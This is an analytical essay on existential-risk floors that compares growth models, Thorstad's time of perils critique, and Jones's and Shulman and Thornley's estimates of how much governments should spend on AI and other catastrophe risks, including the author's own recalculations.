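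Under this assumption, the argument for faster growth reverses. If technology grew at 1% a year instead of 2%, the halfway point would move from 360 years to about 650. If technology stopped, the floor would stay at 1 in 100,000, which by itself would put the halfway point 69,000 years away. But in the growth model, a world that froze its technology in 2024 would also keep the removable hazard of about 0.1% a year, so half of all histories would end within 700 years, which is still later than with 2% growth. To get anywhere near 69,000 years, the world would also have to become willing to pay for safety without becoming richer, and even that would only delay the catastrophe.

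Something similar happens if safeguards share a weakness. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the hazard from individual safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk, and each safeguard on it fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. This case favours the growth argument. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and people give up consumption more slowly.

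The argument depends heavily on safeguards failing independently of one another. If each one fails half the time, ten of them let through 1 accident in 1,024, and twenty let through about 1 in a million. But if 1 accident in 1,000 gets past all the safeguards for the same reason, such as a hostile insider with access to everything, ten safeguards let through about 1 in 500, and twenty still let through about 1 in 1,000. Since each unit of consumption brings its own risk, this remaining risk grows with the size of the economy.

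The appendix also covers a hazard proportional to consumption. The planner then eventually limits consumption, but catastrophe is still certain, because only consumption falling towards zero would prevent it. So a 1 in 1,000 chance of all safeguards failing together would undo the growth argument, however many safeguards people added. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate that chance.

### How much permanent risk a planner would accept

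People may be able to choose whether to take on a new risk floor. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study one such choice, whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such AI, once built, to take over the most important decisions. Extinction could follow at once, or later, after a risk had built up unnoticed. They ask how much of this risk a planner would accept in return for much faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

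Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a great deal for safety. If nothing can reduce the extinction risk to zero, the planner may prefer to do without the technology. The exception is a planner whose utility can grow without limit, because enormous wealth can then outweigh the chance of extinction, but even that planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

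The utility function in the growth model helps to explain why the tolerance is so low. With γ at 1.5, a year of life at 2024 consumption has a utility of 1.33, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 2. Suppose a technology would make everyone limitlessly rich overnight but bring a permanent hazard, and the alternative is safe growth at 2% a year. A planner with a discount rate of 2% would accept a hazard of at most 0.6% a year, and one with a discount rate of 0.1% would accept only about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. These figures combine Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters with an invented choice, and they are not results of Growiec and Prettner. The acceptable floor shrinks as the planner cares more about the future, because a more patient planner gains the same wealth but would lose more in a catastrophe.

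A floor can therefore be a reason to spend more on safety if people have not yet taken on that risk, but it makes safety work harder to justify once it is in place.

### What safety is worth if risk never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to ask what it is worth to reduce existential risk for one century. The model has no economy in it. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

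v·[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v·(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% a century the future is worth 4 centuries, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose some project lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)·r, and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Survival brings the value of this century and of all the centuries that may follow, which add up to

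v·[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v/r.

The project is therefore worth f·r × v/r = f·v, which doesn't depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk saves humanity in 10% of cases, and the future it saves averages 5 centuries. Halving a 2% risk saves humanity in only 1% of cases, but the future it saves averages 50 centuries, so both projects are worth half a century.

The result is surprising because people who want more work on existential risk often base their case on how high the risk is. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is, and removing it entirely is worth only as much as one century. A cut of a given absolute size is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, and a hundredth of that when it is 20%.

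A single century still has great value. With 10 billion people alive, it contains a trillion years of human life, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 100 billion life-years. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that work on existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, so that even a tiny chance of success is worth more than curing diseases or ending poverty. A project that cuts this century's risk by one part in a trillion would be worth a single life-year, and helping a few people out of poverty may be worth more.

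Other assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad supposes that later centuries are more valuable because more people live in them or people live better. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5 centuries instead of 0.1. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. He also considers a project that lowers the risk in every century. A permanent 10% cut is then worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

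Exponential growth in value is the exception. The sum becomes infinite if value grows by at least 25% a century (about 0.2% a year) while the risk stays at 20%. *High risk, low reward* rejects this kind of growth as implausible. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and a person a million times richer is not a million times happier. The growth model supports the second point when γ is above 1. This assumption, which lets people become safe enough to survive, also puts an upper limit on utility, so extra wealth cannot make the future endlessly more valuable. The number of people could still grow, but not exponentially forever on finite resources.

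High risk also discounts future benefits, much as impatience does in economists' usual models. A risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.22% a year, so a benefit 1,000 years away counts for 11% of the same benefit now, and one 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing. *High risk, low reward* points out that someone could use this to play down the far future without claiming that later people matter less.

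### What the time of perils has to claim

The cancellation happens because the same r appears twice, once as the danger now and once as the danger for ever after. Those need not be equal. If the risk is r this century and a floor of m in every century after it, then survival is worth v/m instead of v/r, and the project is worth

f·r·v/m.

A project that removes a tenth of a 20% risk is worth a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20% a century. The project is worth 2 centuries if the risk later falls to 1% a century, and 200 if it falls to 0.01%, which is Ord's estimate for natural dangers. The value of the same project therefore varies 2,000-fold with an assumption about the distant future.

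High present risk now strengthens the case for safety, because r no longer cancels. With a floor of 0.01%, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case therefore applies to people who think the danger will persist, not to those who expect great danger now and very little later. The latter view is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

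It also depends on when the risk falls. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries. Most of the value of a project in the first century depends on humanity surviving the remaining N − 1, so that part of the value shrinks in proportion to (1 − r)^(N − 1). The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century. The first row comes from the formula above, and Thorstad calculates the others.

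| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | 0.1% a century | 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* illustrates why the length of a dangerous period matters with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to do almost anything to get through the weekend. If it lasts a year, survival is practically impossible, and the person would do better to enjoy the remaining days.

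So the time of perils hypothesis requires that the danger end soon, that the later risk be very low, and that it stay low for thousands of centuries. The growth model supports the second and third claims more readily than the first. In the simulation, the hazard does not fall below 1% a century until about 2700, or below 0.01% until about 3850. But it never reaches 20% a century, so the long wait does less damage than the table suggests. The removable risk over the next hundred years is about 14%. With a natural floor of 1 in 870,000 a year, a project that removed a tenth of this risk would lengthen humanity's expected future by roughly 80 centuries. Someone who accepts the growth model should therefore reject Thorstad's low valuation, even with a natural floor. A floor of 0.1% a year from other sources would cut the gain to about a tenth of a century.

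### Risk in one century and risk over all time

Some of the largest claims about the value of safety work depend on similar assumptions about later risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which would allow 10^16 lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

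The arithmetic is right if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. But people can mainly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. Thorstad points out that to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in each century. That is around 100,000 times lower than a 20% risk per century.

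A floor makes the problem worse because it limits the chance of surviving a billion years, whatever anyone does. With a floor of 1 in 870,000 a year, that chance is at most e^(−1,149), which is effectively zero. The floor would have to be about 60 times lower for the chance to reach one in 100 million. The true natural rate could be that low, since 1 in 870,000 is only an upper limit. In any case, a project's value should be its effect on the risks it can change, multiplied by the value of a future whose length accounts for the risks it can't.

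Thorstad calls ignoring those other risks a second mistake, and uses a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show its effect. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that if the programme prevented a catastrophe, humanity would survive for another million years with a population of 10 billion. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 2% a century, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life saved.

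Their estimate assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in those million years. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50 per life-year. It rises to $250 if the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per life-year, so at $250 the programme would be worse than those charities, though it had looked hundreds of times better.

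The outcome changes again if the other risks fall to a floor after this century. In every case in the table, the programme affects only this century's risk, and the cases differ only in the risk in later centuries.

| Total risk in each later century | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| 20% | $250 |
| 1% | $12.50 |
| 0.01% | 20 cents |
| None | 12.5 cents |

Thorstad gives the first figure, and the others follow from the same calculation. A natural floor hardly changes the original estimate. A floor of 1% a century makes the programme a hundred times less cost-effective, though still better value than the health charities. So background risk defeats the case for this programme only if it stays very high. The programme's assumed effect matters just as much, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of a 1% cut in risk for $250 billion was a stylised guess.

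### Thorstad's doubts about the growth argument

The value of safety then depends on whether there is good reason to expect risk to fall soon and stay low. Thorstad considers several reasons, including settlement of other planets, and mentions but does not assess the idea that advanced AI could make the world safe.

One of them is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought that technology was advancing faster than wisdom, and Ord has suggested that humanity could grow up as a whole, acquiring virtues such as unity and patience. *High risk, low reward* argues that neither explains how this would reduce risk enough. On unity, for example, it points out that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so a perfectly united world would give safety at most about twenty times the weight that they do now. That would be useful, but the paper argues that it probably could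 not lower the risk by the several orders of magnitude that the hypothesis needs.

This may be too strict, since the weight people give to safety and the risk that remains are different quantities. If each unit of spending halves the risk, a twentyfold increase in spending could cut the risk by a factor of far more than twenty, but if returns diminish steeply, the risk might barely fall. Without a curve that relates spending to risk, we can't tell from a change in the weight people give to safety how much the risk would change.

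Thorstad thinks the growth argument is probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he criticises the 2020 version on two grounds. The first is that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about existential risk mostly fear new technology, especially AI and engineered pathogens. Technology cannot simply replace consumption in the formula, because in the 2020 model technology is an input to production and consumption is an output, so results about one need not hold for the other.

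Safety research may also create dangers. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks such systems might do more harm than good. The planner in the 2020 model lowers the hazard by moving workers and scientists into safety, but if that work creates new dangers, the move could fail to lower the hazard or even raise it.

The second reason is that the model assumes good decisions. In practice, countries leave one another to pay for safety, and politicians who face an election in a few years gain little from preventing a disaster in a few centuries.

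Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this, writing that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis had mostly asserted it "without strong defense". They offer their 2024 model as a defence, and reply that Thorstad's criticism concerns an earlier draft and that the new model is robust to it. They are right that the criticism concerns the earlier draft, because the hazard in the 2024 model rises directly with technology. The planner in that model can also lower the hazard by banning dangerous methods, so the argument does not depend on inventing safeguards that might themselves be dangerous.

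But the reply does not remove the problem of dangerous safeguards, because the model assumes that enough sacrifice can always bring the hazard as close to zero as the planner likes. If every way of reducing one risk adds a little of another, the hazard has a floor that more sacrifice cannot lower. The reply also does not answer the second ground, since the result still depends on good policy, and it calls for research on how real policy falls short.

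Neither side has measured how much risk will remain in a rich and careful world. Thorstad shows that the usual arguments for a very low risk are incomplete, but not that risk will stay high. His constant risk of 20% per century is itself a strong claim about the distant future. Someone unsure whether the floor is high or low would have to give some weight to the enormous value of safety if it is low.

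In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also allows that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and a floor centuries from now barely affects the value of that work.

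## The case that a floor matters little for how much to spend now

Extinction would kill everyone alive today, so a government could have reason to spend heavily on preventing it even if it ignored later centuries. US agencies value an American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that the risk from AI could justify spending on a similar or larger scale. His model includes a risk floor, so it can be used to test how much the floor changes the answer.

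### How the best level of spending follows

In the model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a dangerous period of about ten years. During that period people divide their income between consumption, c, and safety, z, and if they survive it they face no further danger. A planner who cares only about people now alive chooses z to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(z))·b·V.

V is the value of the life that people have left after the dangerous period, and b discounts it to the present. One more unit of safety spending costs the planner u′(c), the value of a unit of consumption. It lowers the risk by −δ′(z), which is worth −δ′(z)·b·V. The planner should keep spending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

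u′(c) = −δ′(z)·b·V.

The risk curve is again δ(z) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−az), with φ the removable share. The floor, (1 − φ)·δ₀, does not change with z, so it drops out of δ′(z), and the condition becomes

e^(az) = a × φδ₀ × b·V/u′(c).

The right-hand side has three factors. The first, a, is the effectiveness of spending, and it comes from a guess about how much of the removable risk spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline guess is half, which makes a 6.9 over a ten-year period. The second, φδ₀, is the removable risk, which is 0.5% in the baseline.

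The third factor is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of consumption at the 2023 American average of $56,000. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left after the dangerous decade, which reduces the figure to 135 years. Discounting at 1% a year reduces it further, to about 122. This factor shrinks as spending rises, because people with less to consume value each remaining unit more.

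With no spending, the right-hand side, which is the product of the three factors, is 4.2 in the baseline and the left-hand side is 1, so the first unit of safety is well worth buying. As spending rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side falls, until both reach about 3 at 15.8% of GDP a year.

### What the floor changes

Jones reports results for φ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first and last rows of the table follow from his condition.

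| Removable share (φ) | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Of which floor | Of which removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% | 0.80% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 0.67% | 0.50% | 0.17% |
| 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 23.2 | 0.20% | none | 0.20% |

The optimal residual risk, shown in the last column, varies much less than the floor does. Rearranging the condition shows why. The planner stops when the remaining removable risk equals u′(c)/(a·b·V), which does not contain φ. With the baseline numbers, this threshold is 0.12%, and it rises to 0.20% as heavy spending makes consumption scarcer.

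The same figure determines when the best spending is zero. If the removable risk starts below 0.12%, even the first unit of safety costs more than it is worth. With a starting risk of 1%, this happens when φ is below about 0.12, meaning the floor is above 0.88%. Jones's simpler approximation puts the threshold for φ nearer 0.17.

Whether the floor matters therefore depends on what people already know. If they know that spending can remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP whether the floor is zero or 5%. But experts in surveys estimate the total risk, which could be almost entirely removable or almost entirely floor. Someone who starts from a survey needs an estimate of φ, and depending on its value, the best spending can be anywhere from zero to 23% of GDP.

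A floor in later years barely changes how much this planner should spend now. If a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year that no spending could remove followed the dangerous decade, it would shorten the lives that people are paying to protect by only about 1.5%, and the best spending would fall from 15.8% to 15.6%. A hazard of 1% a year would end humanity within about a century on average, yet it would lower the best spending only to about 14%. This is the strongest evidence in the model for the view that the floor can be ignored for now.

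### Guesses about the inputs

Nobody has measured φ or the effectiveness of spending. In a rough version of the calculation, Jones finds the ratio of safety spending to consumption by multiplying three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of life in years of consumption. His March 2025 paper uses 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8%. His July 2025 slides use 0.1, 0.1% and 180, which give the same result, and his August slides return to the March values.

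To allow for this uncertainty, he ran 10 million simulations, each drawing its values at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 0.99. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. He then repeated the simulations with a small allowance for future people, equal in number to the present population, and again with a starting risk of up to 10%.

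| | People now alive, risk up to 2% | One future generation as well | People now alive, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, % of GDP | 8.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Runs in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Almost every run gives spending of either zero or at least 1% of GDP. The runs that give zero are ones in which the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

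However, the 8.1% averages the choices of planners who each know their own numbers, and real governments have to choose without knowing them. A planner who knows only the ranges should weigh all the possibilities at once, and by the same formulas would spend about 11% of GDP. So the zeros in a third of the runs do not imply a one-in-three chance that a government should spend nothing today.

If φ is the only uncertain quantity, the uncertainty makes no difference to this planner, because φ enters the condition as a multiplier and only its average matters. An even chance that all or none of the risk is removable gives the same 15.8% as a φ of 0.5.

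*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, by the economist Danial Lashkari, raises the possibility of a more cautious planner who judges each action by its worst plausible outcome. If φ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the worst case is always 0.2, and the best spending is 5.9%. If φ could be zero, the worst case is that all the money is wasted, so the planner spends nothing. Caution about the floor therefore reduces spending, even though caution about the size of the risk increases it.

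Jones kept the same simulation results in his August 2025 slides. The book chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but changes the period in which the risk might arise from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones again gave an average of just over 8% and zero spending in about a third of runs.

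### A decade of spending, counted as a year

These figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting calculation that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk in the baseline. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, yet eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. With GDP per head at $86,000, each person gives up about $136,000 to lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $41 million for each life saved, while the model values a life after the dangerous decade at $7.5 million.

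The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A sacrifice that lasts ten years therefore counts as if it lasted one. Counting all ten years makes the cost side of the condition ten times larger:

10 × e^(az) = a × φδ₀ × b·V/u′(c).

In the baseline, the right-hand side starts at 4.2 and the left-hand side at 10, so the best amount to spend is zero. The table gives the best amount for other values, as a percentage of GDP a year.

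| Removable share (φ) | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 13.4 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 15.8 | 23.2 |

The last column matches the figures that Jones gives for a risk of 1%. If the correction is right, his conclusions hold for people who think the risk is about ten times higher than his baseline, as many experts do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though Lashkari lists several biases that could distort such answers. A planner who knew only that the risk lay between 0 and 10%, and who used the other ranges from the simulations, would spend about 5% of GDP, but would spend nothing if the range were 0 to 2%.

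The correction also makes the floor more important, because spending is then worthwhile only if it can remove more than about 1.2 percentage points of risk. With a starting risk of 5%, φ has to be above about 0.24, and with a starting risk of 1% no value of φ is high enough.

### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a risk curve. They study catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which together come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since at least five-ninths of the world's people would die, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

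They propose a package that includes vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

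Americans alive today would get about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Their case holds even if very little of the risk can be removed. Counting only Americans alive today, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the 1.85%. So the package could still be worth buying if the floor made up 95% of today's risk.

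The package also has to work as well as they think. It costs about 1.3% of one year's US GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve, that much spending would lower the risk by only 0.0045 percentage points, about 1/22 of the 0.1 points they assume. Each American life saved would then cost about $27 million, and the package would fail the test. The comparison is rough because his curve covers only AI, while they allot only about $10 billion to AI and most of the money to biological defence.

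However, the two calculations disagree about how much the first few hundred billion dollars would achieve, which matters more here than the height of the floor. Shulman and Thornley support their figure by imagining the many ways the world might be, given the present evidence, and estimating that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for neglected problems with cheap remedies, but it rests on their judgment.

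They also claim that a government which spent only what present people's interests justify would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to the future. One reason is that the most effective measures are cheap enough to be justified by present people's interests alone. Another is that each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 0.25 points if wastewater monitoring has already halved the second chance.

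The claim looks weaker on Jones's exponential curve. If the starting risk is 10% and half of it can be removed, a planner who counts only people now alive removes about two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves 1.7 percentage points of it. A planner who gave enormous weight to the future would remove nearly all of it. "Almost as much" is right only if returns diminish faster than they do on this curve.

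### Whether people can and would buy safety

In the model, money spent on safety reduces only consumption, while AI develops at its own pace and income grows regardless. Lashkari asks whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. He notes that most of the measures in a well-known 2024 list of proposals for managing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. If the most effective measure is to build AI more slowly, people would lose or wait longer for growth and medical progress, which the model leaves out. He also puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% would be many times larger than AI investment itself.

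Slowing AI as well as funding research might remove risk that no amount of research can, which would raise φ, but slowing down might also cost far more than research. In earlier work on AI and growth, Jones found that people who value extra consumption much less as they grow richer would accept an extinction risk of 2% or less in return for 10% yearly growth. They would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates from other causes. People with that much to gain from AI would be reluctant to delay it, even if they thought it was dangerous.

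Governments' past spending on asteroid defence suggests they would spend much less than the model recommends. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence cut the chance of a strike destroying the US population by 12 in a million over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in the AI calculation. If people valued protection from extinction this little, the best spending in the baseline would be zero even before the correction for units.

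Chevalier instead calls the case for significant investment in AI safety "incontrovertible" and offers other explanations for the low spending. The public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country can leave the cost to others. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because a country that ignores the danger may also profit from building the technology. In the interview with Gilson, Jones describes the same problem among AI companies, each of which reasons that slowing down alone would not make the world safer.

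### After the dangerous decade

Everything so far concerns a danger that comes once. If a similar danger returned every decade, a planner who counted only people alive at the time would face the same choice again and again. With costs counted over all ten years, this planner would do nothing about a removable risk below about 1.2% a decade. Left in place, a risk of that size would end humanity after about 850 years on average, even with no floor.

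As the world grew richer, the planner would act on smaller risks, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With the utility function that Jones uses, doubling everyone's consumption more than doubles the ratio of the value of life to a year's consumption. After one doubling, the planner would act on any removable risk above about 0.5% a decade. In a rich enough world, the planner would remove almost all the removable risk, and how long humanity lasted would depend on the floor.

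The floor matters much sooner to a planner who counts future people. Suppose the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and costs cover all ten years. Concern for people now alive justifies no spending, while adding one future generation, as in the simulations, justifies about 2.7% of GDP a year. Suppose instead that every future year counts as much as one of the years that living people have left. With a later floor of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect another 1,000 years, and the best spending would be 29% of GDP. With a floor of 1 in 870,000, the best spending would be 84%. The extra 55% of GDP would lower the risk by only about 0.07 percentage points.

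Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could keep up sacrifices on that scale, which is one reason they rest their case on people alive today. They would still let citizens pay as much for the future as the citizens want to. Each year, an average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion for refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

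## The case that uncertainty about the floor favours a long future

The best level of safety spending for a planner who counts future people depends heavily on the later floor, which is unknown. Averaging the possible floors makes the future look far too short, because a very low floor, even if unlikely, can add thousands of centuries to its expected length, while a high floor at worst adds almost nothing.

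### Three possible floors

Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a permanent floor of 1% a century, 9% to a floor of 0.01% and 1% to a floor of 0.0001%. Suppose also that safety spending has already removed all the risk above the floor.

| Floor per century | Credence | Average future with this floor | Contribution to the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 centuries | 90 centuries |
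| 0.01% | 9% | 10,000 centuries | 900 centuries |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 1,000,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |

The expected length of the future is 10,990 centuries, and 91% of it comes from the floor that this person thinks least likely. The average of the three floors is 0.90% a century, and a civilisation that faced that risk every century would last 111 centuries on average, about a hundredth as long.

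The expected length is a poor guide to what will probably happen, since half of all histories in this example end within 81 centuries. As time passes, a growing share of the surviving histories have low floors.

| Centuries from now | Chance of surviving until then | Survivors with the 1% floor | Survivors with the 0.01% floor | Survivors with the 0.0001% floor | Average hazard per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
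| 0 | 100% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.90% |
| 100 | 43% | 77% | 21% | 2% | 0.77% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.04% | 89% | 11% | 0.009% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% | practically 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.008% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | practically 0 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.0001% |

The average hazard falls about a hundredfold in the first 1,000 centuries, even though each possible floor stays constant. Similarly, if most of the light bulbs in a box are faulty, the ones still burning after a month are mostly good, so fewer fail each day even though no bulb has improved.

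### From interest rates to survival

The argument comes from the economics of discounting. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value costs and benefits centuries away, such as those of climate change, when future interest rates are uncertain. At an interest rate r, a dollar in year t is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, a number economists call the discount factor. Weitzman averaged the discount factors over the possible rates instead of averaging the rates themselves. He proved that the effective rate then tends towards the lowest possible one as t grows, because the discount factors for higher rates become too small to affect the average much.

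The proof carries over to survival if a hazard takes the place of the interest rate. With credence pⱼ in each possible floor mⱼ, the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = Σ pⱼ·e^(−mⱼt),

and the average hazard among the survivors is

Σ wⱼ·mⱼ, where wⱼ = pⱼ·e^(−mⱼt) / S(t).

The weight wⱼ is the share of survivors with floor mⱼ. Relative to the share with the lowest floor, it shrinks by a factor of e^(−(mⱼ − m_min)t), so the average hazard approaches the lowest floor. At any moment, the average hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the floors among the survivors.

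The weak point in Weitzman's own version is that he gave no fundamental justification for averaging discount factors, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in a passage a commenter quotes under the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero*. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier showed that judging projects by their expected value at a future date, instead of today, gives an effective rate that rises towards the highest possible one. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about why. The survival version avoids this problem because, by the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is the average of the chances under each floor, whatever date is used to value projects.

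Both versions require the uncertain quantity to stay fixed. Weitzman wrote that if low rates persist for a very long time but not for ever, his result holds for far-distant centuries but fails for even more distant millennia. A civilisation's floor might likewise change with its technology and politics. If the floor were redrawn at random every century, with the odds in the example, humanity would face a 0.90% risk each century and last 111 centuries on average. If it were redrawn every 10,000 centuries, the average would be about 790 centuries, still far below the 10,990 for a permanent floor.

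Persistence is hard to establish even for interest rates. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of US data to compare a model in which rates follow a random walk with one in which they return to an average, and the data were not enough to distinguish the two. No comparable record exists for the risk floor of a technological civilisation.

### The argument in the debate about extinction

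Thorstad's calculations fix the later risk in advance, as does the simple model he took from Ord and from Adamczewski's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017). Several replies to him and to similar arguments object that the later risk is uncertain.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, one of these replies, starts from Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, which implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, and calls that chance much too high. Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, argues that people should discount future welfare only for the chance that it never happens, which he puts at about 0.01% a year. Someone who found Stern and Ng equally credible might average the two rates to 0.055% a year, which gives an average future of about 1,800 years. Giving each rate a 50% chance instead gives an average future of 5,500 years, and the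 average hazard falls to 0.011% a year after 5,000 years. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 18%, against 1 in 22,000 at Stern's rate alone.

The same reasoning applies to a danger that may not exist, such as a technology that may prove impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some technology will always carry a risk of 1% a century, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. There is then at least a 90% chance that the technology never destroys humanity, whereas a steady risk of 0.1% a century, the average of the two cases, would make catastrophe certain in the end.

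*The discount rate is not zero* defends a lasting positive rate because present threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technology keeps getting easier to access. It estimates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. Shulman replied, citing Weitzman, that the argument needs well over 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable condition, and he thinks the chance of reaching one is above 50%. A later comment in the thread suggests a remaining risk of about one in a million per century. With 1% credence in this floor and 99% in a future of 8,200 years, the expected future would be about 1 million years. With 50% credence in each, it would be about 50 million years.

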